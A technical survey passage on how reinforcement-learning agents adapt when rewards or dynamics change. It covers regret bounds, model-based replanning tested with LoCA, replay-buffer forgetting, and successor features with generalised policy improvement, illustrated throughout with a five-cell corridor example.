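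The stronger impossibility result, which Jin and colleagues credit to Tian and colleagues (2021), is that under bandit feedback the worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{2^L T}$ until it reaches its maximum, however much computing power the agent has. A combination lock that opens only after the right sequence of 20 left-or-right choices shows why. With fixed dynamics, the agent can learn which states lie on the way to opening the lock. If the adversary shuffles those states at random in every episode, the agent learns nothing from them and has to try whole sequences, of which there are about a million.

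Schlisselberg and colleagues fill in the cases between these results. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions, and an adversary that picks both rewards and dynamics, the achievable static regret is, up to logarithmic factors:

| What the agent sees after an episode | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| All rewards and all transition probabilities | $\sqrt{H^3 S K}$ |
| The rewards on its path and all transition probabilities | $\sqrt{H^3 S^2 A K}$ |
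| Only its own path and the rewards on it | $\sqrt{A^H S K}$ |

Regret grows exponentially with episode length only when the agent has to infer the changing dynamics from its own path. Hidden rewards alone do not cause this. If the adversary controls the dynamics at only a few steps of each episode, regret is exponential only in the number of those steps.

Jin and colleagues achieve static regret of order $\sqrt{T} + C$, where $C$ is the total amount by which the dynamics depart from a fixed rule. The bound has no such term for the rewards, which can change arbitrarily. If the dynamics stay fixed, static regret is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{T}$, however much the rewards change.

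### The price of keeping up

Dynamic regret is a stricter measure. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) bounds it in terms of the total variation $V$, which is the largest change in any reward plus the largest change in any set of transition probabilities at each step, summed over time. The paper's agent starts learning from scratch at planned intervals, and its regret is at most of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, multiplied by factors for the size of the environment.

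A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Suppose the agent restarts every $n$ steps. It loses about $\sqrt{n}$ in reward each time it learns from scratch, or $T/\sqrt{n}$ in total. Between restarts it relies on data that may be out of date, which loses about $nV$ in total. Restarting more often increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two losses are equal when $n = (T/V)^{2/3}$, where each is $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For a million steps and a total variation of 1, the agent should restart every 10,000 steps, and each loss is about 10,000. If the variation is 8, it should restart every 2,500 steps, and each loss doubles.

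An earlier bound by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer has the same form, but with the number of changes in place of $V$. The two bounds are similar when the reward makes a few large changes, but differ widely when it changes gradually. If the reward drifts by one millionth at every step for a million steps, its total variation is only 1, but it has changed a million times, which makes the older bound useless.

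Ortner and colleagues point out that the exponents of $V$ and $T$ are already the best possible for bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers in a single state. Because these problems have no dynamics to learn, perfect knowledge of the dynamics can't improve the exponents for an agent that sees only the rewards it receives. If the reward drifts at a steady rate, both $V$ and the bound grow in proportion to $T$.

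Fixed dynamics do limit how much the best achievable average reward can shift. Ortner and colleagues show that the shift is at most the variation in rewards plus $D$ times the variation in transition probabilities, and the second term is zero when the dynamics are fixed. $D$ is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between. In a large building, a small change to how the doors work can therefore shift the best average reward far more than an equally small change to the rewards.

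### Forgetting one entry at a time

A restart is wasteful when most of the model is still correct. In the corridor, an agent that restarts after the switch to task B loses what it learned about walking, even though only one reward changed. If it instead pools all its data, it keeps that knowledge but averages the old reward of 4 with the new reward of 1.

Maity, Modak and Toso (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, propose a compromise in which every entry of the model has its own memory. For each reward, the agent computes an average and a confidence interval from the current period. It then adds the previous period's data, computes a new interval, and continues backwards. It stops when no single value lies in all the intervals, and uses the longest memory for which one did. It does the same for the transition probabilities of each state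 and action, and plans with the resulting model. In the corridor, this agent would drop the old data for the left exit once the intervals no longer shared a value, and keep everything else. If a change is too small to detect, the agent may keep pooling old and new data, but the resulting error is also small.

Maity and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 50 states and 4 actions, where some rewards and transition probabilities changed at the start of every period. They compared it with restarting, pooling all the data, and using one memory length for every entry, set to the shortest that any entry needed. When four rewards and four sets of transition probabilities changed each time, the new method's loss over the last 40 periods was 28.2% lower than with the shared memory length. When only one of each changed, it was 65.2% lower, because more of the old data was still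 valid. The agent that pooled all the data got worse over time.

The theory behind the method assumes that the agent knows when each period begins and what fraction of the entries can change, and that its data come from independent draws covering every state and action. It therefore doesn't address the problem in the switch from task B to task A, where the agent kept walking right and never discovered that the left exit had improved.

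Under these assumptions, the long-run average loss is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon/H}$ when the fraction $\varepsilon$ of entries that change is small enough, where $H$ is now the number of observations per period. The agent needs to remember only about $1/\varepsilon$ periods. In the analysis, with rewards of at most 1 in size, an error in the transition probabilities can matter $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times as much as an equal error in a reward. This ratio is nine at a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward-only change leaves the transition probabilities, where errors can matter most, unchanged.

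### Exploring before the reward is known

An agent can also prepare by exploring before it has a reward. Chi Jin, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). After exploring, their agent receives a reward function and must find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, without taking another step in the environment.

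"Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning" proves that about $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of exploration, multiplied by a polynomial in the episode length, are enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The same data work for any number of reward functions, including ones that an adversary picks after seeing the data. Doubling the number of states or halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this number of episodes.

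The amount of data needed grows with the square of the number of states because the later reward is unknown. If one reward is given in advance, the agent only needs to estimate the expected value of what comes next for each state and action. If the reward could be anything, it needs the probabilities of all $S$ possible next states, which takes about $S$ times as much data. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same square, so no exploration method can avoid it.

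For each state, the agent learns a policy that reaches it as often as possible, by treating arrival as the reward. It then collects data with a mixture of these policies. It can ignore states that no policy reaches with appreciable probability, because they add almost nothing to any policy's return. In the corridor, this would have supplied the data missing for an agent that had only ever walked left. The guarantee assumes that the agent is told the new reward function. If it has to discover the rewards by trial, it still needs to visit the places where they changed.

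### The computing behind an update

Even an agent with a perfect model and a known new reward has to work out what to do. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, study how much computation this takes when state-action pairs keep changing one at a time. The agent only has to maintain an estimate of the best achievable value from the starting state. They prove that in the worst case, updating this estimate after each change takes time nearly proportional to $S \times A \times H$, the number of states times actions times steps, which is hardly less time than solving the whole problem again.

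The proof relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that implies P ≠ NP. Roughly, it holds that no algorithm for logical satisfiability problems can do much better than trying every combination. If the hypothesis is true, it is also hard to determine, given two long lists of sets, whether some set on the second list lies entirely inside a set on the first. Papadimitriou and Peng turn this problem into a decision process. The agent picks a set from the first list and lands on a random element of it. If that element belongs to the current set from the second list, the agent moves to a state that gives rewards. Otherwise it moves to one that gives none. Suppose the first list contains {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If the current set is {3, 4}, picking {3, 4} always leads to rewards. If the current set changes to {1, 3}, either choice leads to rewards half the time. An algorithm that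 kept the best value up to date as the current set changed would therefore solve the problem.

Papadimitriou and Peng describe the theorem as covering changes to "the probabilities or the reward", and their definition of an update allows both. But their proof uses a sequence of changes that keeps all rewards fixed. Some of these changes alter which elements the agent can land on after picking a set, and the rest redirect elements to the rewarding or the unrewarding state. The proof therefore does not establish that reward-only changes are hard. Redirecting an element has much the same effect as turning a payoff on or off, so a version of the theorem for reward-only changes seems plausible, but it would need its own proof.

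Adding a new action takes much less computation. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that needs time of order $H^5/\varepsilon^3$ per added action, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. New actions can only raise the best values, so the algorithm can wait until a value has risen noticeably before propagating the change, and each value can rise that much only a limited number of times. The same method handles an increase in reward, which has the same effect on the best value as adding a copy of the action with the higher reward. Lowering a reward is not equivalent to adding an action, because the old action would have to be removed.

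These results apply to the worst case and to exact tables of states. Papadimitriou and Peng leave open what happens when the agent approximates its values with a function such as a neural network, though they suspect a similar barrier exists.

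## Replanning with a learned model of the world

An agent that has learned the dynamics of its environment can respond to a new reward by keeping its model, replacing the reward function and planning again. This works very well in small environments with an exact model. But for several years, agents that learned their models with neural networks failed simple tests of this ability, mostly because of how they stored and reused old experience.

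### One planning sweep

Value iteration is a standard planning method for small environments. The planner goes through the states one by one and updates each value:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The hats mark the agent's estimates of the reward and the dynamics. The rule uses the Bellman equation as an update, and the agent can apply it without taking new steps in the environment.

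Suppose the corridor has switched to task B and the planner has changed its estimate for the left exit from 4 to 1. It sets all five values to 0 and sweeps from cell 5 to cell 1:

| Cell | Value of going left | Value of going right | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 2 (exit) | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 2.00 = 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 1.80 = 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 1.62 = 1.46 | 1.46 |
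| 1 | 1 (exit) | 0.9 × 1.46 = 1.31 | 1.31 |

These are the exact values for task B, and right is now the best direction in every cell. The sweep order helped, since going from cell 1 to cell 5 would have taken five sweeps. If the planner had started from its old task A values instead of zeros, it would have needed six sweeps in either direction, because outdated values keep each other too high, as in Q-learning. But the planner's extra sweeps take only computing time, whereas the Q-learning agent had to walk the corridor again for each correction.

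### The Local Change Adaptation test

Van Seijen and colleagues designed a test of whether an agent can do this, based on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and rodents. Their Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup has two exits, T1 and T2, with the same rewards as the corridor's left and right exits. A one-way zone surrounds T1, and an agent that enters it can't leave without ending the episode. In the corridor, a one-way door from cell 2 into cell 1 would have this effect.

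Training has three phases, and nobody tells the agent when a new one begins:

1. The agent trains on task A, and its episodes start anywhere.
2. The reward switches to task B, and every episode starts inside the zone. The agent sees the new reward of 1 many times but never sees anything outside the zone.
3. The agent continues on task B, with episodes that start anywhere again.

The second phase is the difficult one because the agent should now head for T2 when it is outside the zone, but all its new information comes from inside the zone. A model-free learner corrects its values only where it has new experience, so it cannot work out what to do outside the zone.

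In the original version, the experimenters measured performance only in the third phase. They started test episodes roughly midway between the exits and recorded how often the agent reached the better one within a time limit. The LoCA regret was the accumulated shortfall from a perfect score, and zero regret meant that the agent had adapted.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Yi Wan and colleagues revised the test. They objected that the score depended on the cut-off and on where the test episodes started, and that in an environment with random movements even the best policy sometimes ends at the wrong exit. They added that almost any learner improves in the third phase, when it can visit the whole environment again, so the size of the regret is a poor measure of planning. Their version measures the average return from starting points throughout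 the environment in every phase. They call a method adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return in both the first and second phases, and make no judgement if it fails in the first. They kept the third phase to check that the method can learn task B at all.

### Three planners and one success

Wan and colleagues then compared three planners in a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three stored their models in tables and recomputed the value of one state after each real step.

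| Planner | What its model predicts | Which value it recomputes | Adapted in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | The next state | A random state's | Yes |
| mb-1-c | The next state | The current state's | No |
| mb-2-r | The state two steps ahead | A random state's | No |

The three learned task A about equally well, so a test on a single task would not have told them apart.

The corridor with a one-way door shows why mb-1-c failed even though its model was correct. The agent updates only the value of the cell it is in. In the second phase it is always in cell 1, so it corrects that cell's value to 1 and leaves the others at their task A values. The experimenters then freeze its learning and test it from cell 4. It walks left to cell 2, where it calculates that going on is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 and turning back is worth 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, so it turns back. In cell 3, left is worth 0.9 ×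 3.60 = 3.24 and right only 0.9 × 2.92 = 2.62, so it turns left again. It keeps moving between these two cells and earns nothing.

The planner mb-2-r updates values everywhere, but its predictions depend on the old policy. While it trained on task A, the agent usually went left, so if it happened to step right from cell 3, it nearly always came straight back. The model therefore predicts that an agent that steps right from cell 3 will be back in cell 3 after two steps. Two steps to the right actually lead to cell 5, next to the exit, but more planning with this model won't reliably find that route. A model of the dynamics remains useful after the reward changes only if its predictions don't depend on the policy the agent followed in training.

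In the grid, both failed planners mostly moved back and forth. They scored lower in the second phase than Sarsa(λ), a model-free method whose old policy still led to T1, where it received a reward of 1.

### Why neural world models failed

Deep learning methods did no better at first. Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model and had learned to play Atari games from relatively little data, on a version of Mountain Car. In this standard problem, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. MuZero did not adapt to the changed reward. Wan and colleagues think part of the reason is that MuZero updates its values only for states along the paths it has taken, much as mb-1-c does.

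They also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images. PlaNet searches for good actions at each step, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined experience. Each had to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets in opposite corners. Both learned task A, but neither adapted to task B, whether or not the experimenters emptied the replay buffer (the store of past steps) when the task switched.

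The learned reward predictions explain both failures. With the old data still in the buffer, DreamerV2 kept training on outdated rewards of 4 along with new rewards of 1. In a later repeat of the experiment, it ended up predicting about 2.5 at T1. With an emptied buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else, because all its new data came from the zone. Shrinking the buffer therefore reduces the error from outdated rewards but makes the model forget rewards that haven't changed.

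Wan and colleagues avoided the problem by not using neural networks. Their adaptive linear Dyna uses a linear model with sparse features, so learning about one place hardly affects predictions about others, and it plans from states the agent has visited. It came close to the best possible return in the second phase on Mountain Car, while a neural network version of the method did not.

### Discarding only nearby experience

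A less drastic repair is to change which old steps the agent discards. An ordinary buffer removes the oldest step first, wherever it came from. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), the agent removes the oldest step from the same neighbourhood as the new one. New data from around T1 then replace old data from around T1, and the rest of the buffer stays the same.

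The agent first explores at random and trains a network that maps each state to a point, so that it can tell which states are neighbours. Training moves the points for states one step apart closer together and the points for other states further apart. When a new step arrives, the agent finds all stored steps whose points lie within a fixed distance of the new one, and if there are too many, it deletes the oldest.

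With this buffer, a deep version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car while storing about 30,000 steps. It failed to adapt with even the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million steps. In a small grid world, the largest ordinary buffers did well early in the second phase, when they held enough of both old and new data, but performance fell again as training continued.

The method also made PlaNet and DreamerV2 adaptive. These models train on sequences of steps, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues therefore keep the recorded movements and blank out only the outdated rewards. This suits a reward-only change because the movements in an old record are still correct. The researchers tested the method only where the reward changed, exploration was easy and a goal was about 25 actions away.

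*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes a later method that adapts faster on the same tests. The agent divides the state space into regions with similar rewards and gives each region its own reward predictor. When a reward looks anomalous, the agent clears the old data for that region and retrains its predictor with the rest of the world model frozen. The method takes about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. It also adapted when the rewards were noisy and the zone around T1 became slippery in the second phase. In these experiments the agent always found three regions, namely the two targets and everything else. A reward that varied smoothly across the environment would be harder to divide into regions.

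### Newer world models

Much of the work on newer models changes the dynamics instead of the reward. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated robot walk. They compared replaying everything in the buffer with replaying only the latest 10,000 steps. When they permanently halved the strength of the robot's motors, replaying only the recent steps raised the average return from 177 to 323. It lowered the return from 936 to 735 when nothing changed, and from 481 to 290 when the motors alternated between full and half strength.

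A reward-only change leaves the dynamics the same, as in the condition in which nothing changed, so dropping old data at every new task probably does similar harm. In *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards, without letting them keep data from earlier tasks. After learning to reach a point in a second room, an agent with an ordinary neural world model had forgotten almost everything about how to move in the first, because the new reward had kept it away from that room.

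DRAGO replaces the missing data with synthetic data. One network generates states and actions like those from earlier tasks, and a frozen copy of the old world model predicts the next states. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting places that the old model predicts well and the current one does not, which leads it to look for connections between rooms. DRAGO retained more of the earlier dynamics than ordinary training did and learned related new tasks faster.

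Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues stress that the LoCA test covers only one ability and leaves out others, such as exploration. The test also relies on episodes, with a reset after each one. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out that resets make learning easier because they return the agent to controlled starting points and can undo its effects on its surroundings. Meinert and colleagues also caution that success on any one benchmark does not show that an agent has all the abilities it would need in a long deployment.

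### A model that keeps everything

The Online Agent of Liu and colleagues avoids forgetting by using a model it can solve exactly. The model has one very wide layer of fixed random features and one layer of learned weights $W$. It takes the current state and action and predicts how the state will change.

To compute the features, the agent multiplies the input by random numbers, squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1, and places it on a grid. In the simplest case, the grid has nine points numbered 0 to 8, and a result of 0.6 falls at position 4.8. It activates point 4 with a strength of 0.2 and point 5 with a strength of 0.8, and the other seven stay at zero. Each input therefore activates only a small part of the layer.

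The weights come from regularised least squares. If $\Phi$ contains the features of all past steps and $Y$ the observed changes of state, the agent minimizes

$$\|\Phi W - Y\|^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\|W\|^2$$

where the second term keeps the weights from becoming too large. The solution is

$$W = \Big(\Phi^\top \Phi + \frac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1} \Phi^\top Y$$

The agent needs to store only the two products $\Phi^\top\Phi$ and $\Phi^\top Y$, not its past steps. Both are running sums whose size stays the same however long the agent trains. Steps from all tasks count equally, so the model does not forget what it learned earlier. Equal weighting would be a flaw if the dynamics changed, but they are the same in all tasks. To save time, the agent recalculates only the weights of the features that the latest step activated.

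Liu and colleagues prove that the regret of this shortcut grows very slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{\log T}$ after $T$ steps. Regret here means extra prediction error compared with the best fixed weights, not lost reward. The proof assumes that new inputs look increasingly like the average of earlier ones, so it offers little assurance when a new reward sends the agent somewhere unfamiliar.

The agent plans with the cross-entropy method. It draws 150 random sequences of 15 actions, simulates each in its model and adds up the rewards. It then fits a normal distribution to the best tenth and draws the next batch from that distribution. After three rounds it carries out the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again, starting from the rest of the old plan.

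### Results on Continual Bench

Continual Bench, the robot-arm environment with shared dynamics, has six tasks. The arm has to pick up and place a block, press a button, open a door, unplug a peg, close a window and turn off a tap, in that order. Liu and colleagues chose the order so that consecutive tasks are far apart on the table. They gave each agent the new reward function at every switch and averaged the results over seven runs:

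| World model | Final success on all six tasks | Regret during training |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, current task's data only | 24.9% | 37.7% |
| The same, with limits on changing important weights | 40.0% | 33.6% |
| Neural network with 10,000 stored steps from all tasks | 61.8% | 30.8% |
| Neural network with all past data | 73.1% | 31.0% |
| Online Agent | 72.9% | 27.6% |

Regret in this table is the average gap between perfect success and the agent's success on the task it was learning at the time. The Online Agent matched the network that kept all past data, and it had the lowest regret. One likely reason is that it updated its model after every step, while the networks updated every 250 steps.

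Liu and colleagues also tested soft actor-critic, a model-free method, with several techniques to reduce forgetting. Its best final success rate was 41.7%, and its regret was between 68% and 79%. Even the planner that forgot most of its earlier tasks had about half that regret. But the comparison favors the planners, because they could calculate the reward of any situation they simulated, while a model-free agent learns only from rewards it has received.

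### The limits of replanning

Planning at every step takes a lot of computation. With the settings above, the Online Agent simulates 150 × 15 × 3 = 6,750 steps for each real one, or more than three million in an episode of 500 steps. It also plans only 15 steps ahead. In a corridor whose exits were 20 steps away, every simulated sequence would earn 0, so the planner could not rank one direction above the other. Continual Bench avoids this problem by using rewards that guide the arm along the way.

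Some planners account for rewards beyond the steps they simulate by adding a learned value for the last simulated state. TD-MPC, which Sun and colleagues built DRAGO on, does this. But the learned value depends on the reward function, so for each new task Sun and colleagues reset the value function, the policy and the reward model, and reuse only the dynamics model. The agent then has to relearn the values before it can plan well far ahead.

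A planner also depends on its model being right in places the agent may never have visited. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained Dyna-Q and TD-MPC models in one of four rooms with the same rules of movement, then tested their predictions in the others without further training. When the models received the agent's coordinates, their errors grew in the other rooms, especially far outside the range of the training data. When they received distances to nearby obstacles instead, the errors changed much less. A mixture of the two, which a robot's sensors usually supply, gave results in between. These were errors in predicting a single step, and they can accumulate when a planner simulates 15 steps in a row. The Online Agent has no uncertainty estimate to warn it of these errors.

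Finally, the agent needs the new reward function. If a designer supplies it, as in Continual Bench, the agent can plan for it at once. Otherwise the agent has to learn it from experience, which can be hard when the change is hidden. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) tested Dreamer agents on simulated robots whose target speed changed. Even a version designed to infer the current task had trouble with drastic changes, perhaps because it needed more time to form an accurate belief about the task. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) used DreamerV3 to adapt robots to new dynamics, including a real model car that needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to a single change. The paper leaves new rewards, such as one for deliberate drifting, to future work.

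The LoCA test makes the changed reward easy to discover because the experimenters place the agent right next to it. No one does this when the corridor switches from task B to task A, so a planner would keep walking right, just as the Q-learning agent did.

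## Reusing old policies through successor features

A planner works out a new policy from scratch each time the reward changes. An agent can avoid most of that work if it has stored a summary of where each of its old policies leads. It can then calculate how well each old policy would do under the new reward and use the results to choose its actions.

### Predicting where a policy leads

The idea goes back to the successor representation. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it, so that an agent treats two states as similar if they lead to similar places. For a policy $\pi$, the successor representation is the table

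$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s'\} \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

$M^\pi$ is the occupancy measure with a separate row for each starting state $s$. The value of $s$ is the sum over $s'$ of $M^\pi(s,s')$ times the policy's expected reward in $s'$.

An agent that always walks left from cell 3 of the corridor visits cell 3 immediately, cell 2 after one step and cell 1 after two. Its row for cells 1 to 5 is therefore 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0, 0. Multiplying the first entry by the left payoff gives the policy's value, which is 3.24 in task A and 0.81 in task B.

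A table with a row and a column for every state is impractical in large environments. Successor features replace the visits to states with a short list of events that matter for the reward. Barreto and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

The features $\phi$ describe what happened on a step, and the task vector $w$ gives the worth of each feature. Because $w$ is the same at every step, one can take it out of the expected sum:

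$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_t \cdot w\Big] = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_t\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The vector of successor features, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, does not depend on the reward, so evaluating an old policy under a new reward takes one dot product with the new task vector. The corridor needs only two features, "left exit" and "right exit". Each is 1 on the step through that exit and 0 otherwise, so the task vector is (4, 2) in task A and (1, 2) in task B.

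Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which the features take the place of the reward:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \psi^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\big]$$

For the always-left policy, stepping left gives successor features of (1, 0) from cell 1, (0.9, 0) from cell 2, and (0.81, 0) from cell 3, shrinking by a factor of 0.9 with each extra step. An agent can learn these vectors with any method for learning values, including a version of Q-learning, as long as it makes one prediction per feature.

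The agent learns $w$ separately, by adjusting the weights until $\phi \cdot w$ matches the rewards it receives. After leaving by the left exit once in task B, it can lower the first weight from 4 to 1. The value of walking left then falls in every cell at once, whereas the Q-learning agent had to lower its values one step at a time.

### Combining stored policies

A correct value for an old policy does not by itself improve the agent's behaviour. For that, Barreto and colleagues use generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

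$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Each value is the return from taking the action once and following the stored policy from then on. The values for the corridor in task B are:

| Cell | Left, then always left | Right, then always left | Left, then always right | Right, then always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
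| 3 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 1.46 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 2.00 |

If the agent has stored only the always-left policy, it compares the first two columns of values. It correctly goes right in cell 5, where a single step takes it through the right exit, but it still goes left in cells 1 to 4. From cell 3 it earns only 0.81, even though the successor features are exact and the agent knows the new reward.

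$\psi$ depends on the policy as well as the dynamics, so the stored value for stepping right from cell 4 is for an agent that then turns round and walks to the left exit. That route never reaches the right exit, so the right exit's payoff does not affect the comparison. A planner with a model of single steps can combine them into a route that no old policy took, but successor features predict only what happens under the policy they were learned for. The agent could learn new successor features for its corrected policy and repeat the improvement, but each round would correct only one more cell.

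Once the agent has also stored the always-right policy, it goes right in all five cells, which is optimal. Together the two policies are enough for any pair of exit rewards, including some for which neither is optimal alone. If both exits give a reward of 2, the agent goes left from cells 1 and 2 and right from cells 4 and 5. If both exits carry a penalty of 1, it steps back whenever it is next to an exit, because postponing the penalty makes it smaller. It therefore paces back and forth forever, which is optimal, although neither stored policy does this.

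Barreto and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. Suppose each estimated value is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Then the combined policy satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With exact values, it is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. The second theorem compares it with the best possible policy for the new task. If the stored policies were optimal for the task vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the loss is at most

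$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{max}\, \min_j \|w - w_j\| + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector. The bound grows with the distance between the new task vector and the nearest old one, so an agent should do well on a task that resembles one it has solved.

The bound does not account for any gain from combining policies. Its proof uses only the fact that the combined policy is no worse than the nearest stored one, and then applies the earlier bound on keeping an old policy. Suppose the corridor agent has stored both policies and the reward at the left exit is now 2.5. The new task vector is 1.5 away from the vectors of both task A and task B, so the bound is 2 × 1.5/0.1 = 30, although the actual loss is zero.

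### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

Psychologists have looked for signs that people also store predictions about where their actions lead. In a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, 58 people learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. The sequences then began at the middle picture, and the experimenters swapped either the final rewards or the links between the middle and last pictures. As in the second phase of the LoCA test, participants did not see the first picture of either sequence again until the end, when they had to say which of the two they preferred.

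Swapping the rewards and swapping the links each reversed which starting picture was better, but people adjusted more after the rewards changed. They also answered more slowly after the links changed. A successor representation would produce this difference because its stored predictions can still be used with new rewards, but new links make the predictions for the starting pictures wrong.

A planner that learns about rewards faster than about links might show the same pattern, and *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates this alternative. A second experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, in which 88 people chose their own route through the rooms of a castle, is evidence against it. In one condition, a large new reward changed the best choice in a middle room, and therefore the best first choice. Only rewards had changed, but people adjusted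 about as poorly as they did when the links changed.

This is the same difficulty as storing only the always-left policy, because the old prediction for the first room includes the old choice in the middle room. People still did better than a pure successor representation would allow. A model that combined stored predictions with planning fitted their choices best.

### Which policies to keep

Stored policies can be useless for a new task even when the features can describe its reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent trained only on tasks that penalize picking up objects. The weights of these tasks can be combined to express any reward for the objects, but the best policy in every one of them is to stand still. If a later task rewards picking up objects,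 the agent has no stored policy for doing so.

The second theorem suggests a simple way to manage the stored policies. The agent adds a policy only if the new task vector is more than a set distance from all the old ones. When its memory is full, it replaces the policy whose task vector is closest to the new one. This limits the number of policies, but which ones the agent stores depends on the tasks that happen to come up.

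Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, work out which policies an agent should learn in advance. They assume deterministic dynamics and features that the agent can collect separately. The agent then needs one policy for each feature, which collects that feature and no others. To learn each policy, the agent trains on a task that gives the policy's feature a positive weight and all the others negative weights. If the others had a weight of zero, the agent would have no reason to avoid them, and its predictions would include features it collected by accident.

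Alver and Precup prove that these policies are enough to earn the highest possible total reward for every task vector. They tested the method in a 10 by 10 grid with five items of two types. With two policies, each collecting one type and avoiding the other, the agent could immediately handle the full range of tasks, while several earlier methods for building a diverse set of policies failed. The result applies to undiscounted reward, so it does not guarantee that the agent takes the shortest route. The assumptions can also fail when movement is random, since an agent that slips may collect an item it was trying to avoid.

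For goals with several parts, the saving can be much larger. In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) consider $k$ properties of the world that an agent can control independently, each divided into $m$ ranges. The agent learns $km$ policies, one for bringing each property into each range. Grimm and colleagues prove that combining these policies can achieve at least $(m+1)^k$ goals, with the extra 1 because a goal can leave a property unspecified. With three properties, such as horizontal position, vertical position and colour, and ten ranges for each, 30 policies cover 1,331 goals.

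These goals must not require a particular order of actions. The method could handle putting toys in a box, but not cooking a meal, where the agent must follow the recipe in order.

### From four rooms to a first-person view

The first experiment by Barreto and colleagues used the four-room building described earlier. Every 20,000 steps, the reward for each of the three classes of objects changed to a random number between −1 and 1. Over 250 tasks, the agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies in a simpler way. That method earned about twice as much as Q-learning.

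Some versions of the agent learned the features from data that Q-learning collected in the first 20 tasks. They reached good performance sooner than a version with exact features, probably because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave the agent a useful signal at most steps, not only when it picked something up.

The second experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm with 12 target positions. The agent trained on only four of them, but its performance on the other eight also improved. Its features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had given it a way to describe the tasks it had not trained on.

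The 2018 paper moved the object-collecting problem to a three-dimensional room that the agent saw from a first-person view. The room held televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each task set a reward for each type of object. After training on a few basic tasks with no negative rewards, the agent faced nine new tasks. By combining its stored policies, it performed well almost immediately, even on some tasks with negative rewards. Agents that had to learn a new value function took much longer, although some eventually caught up or did better.

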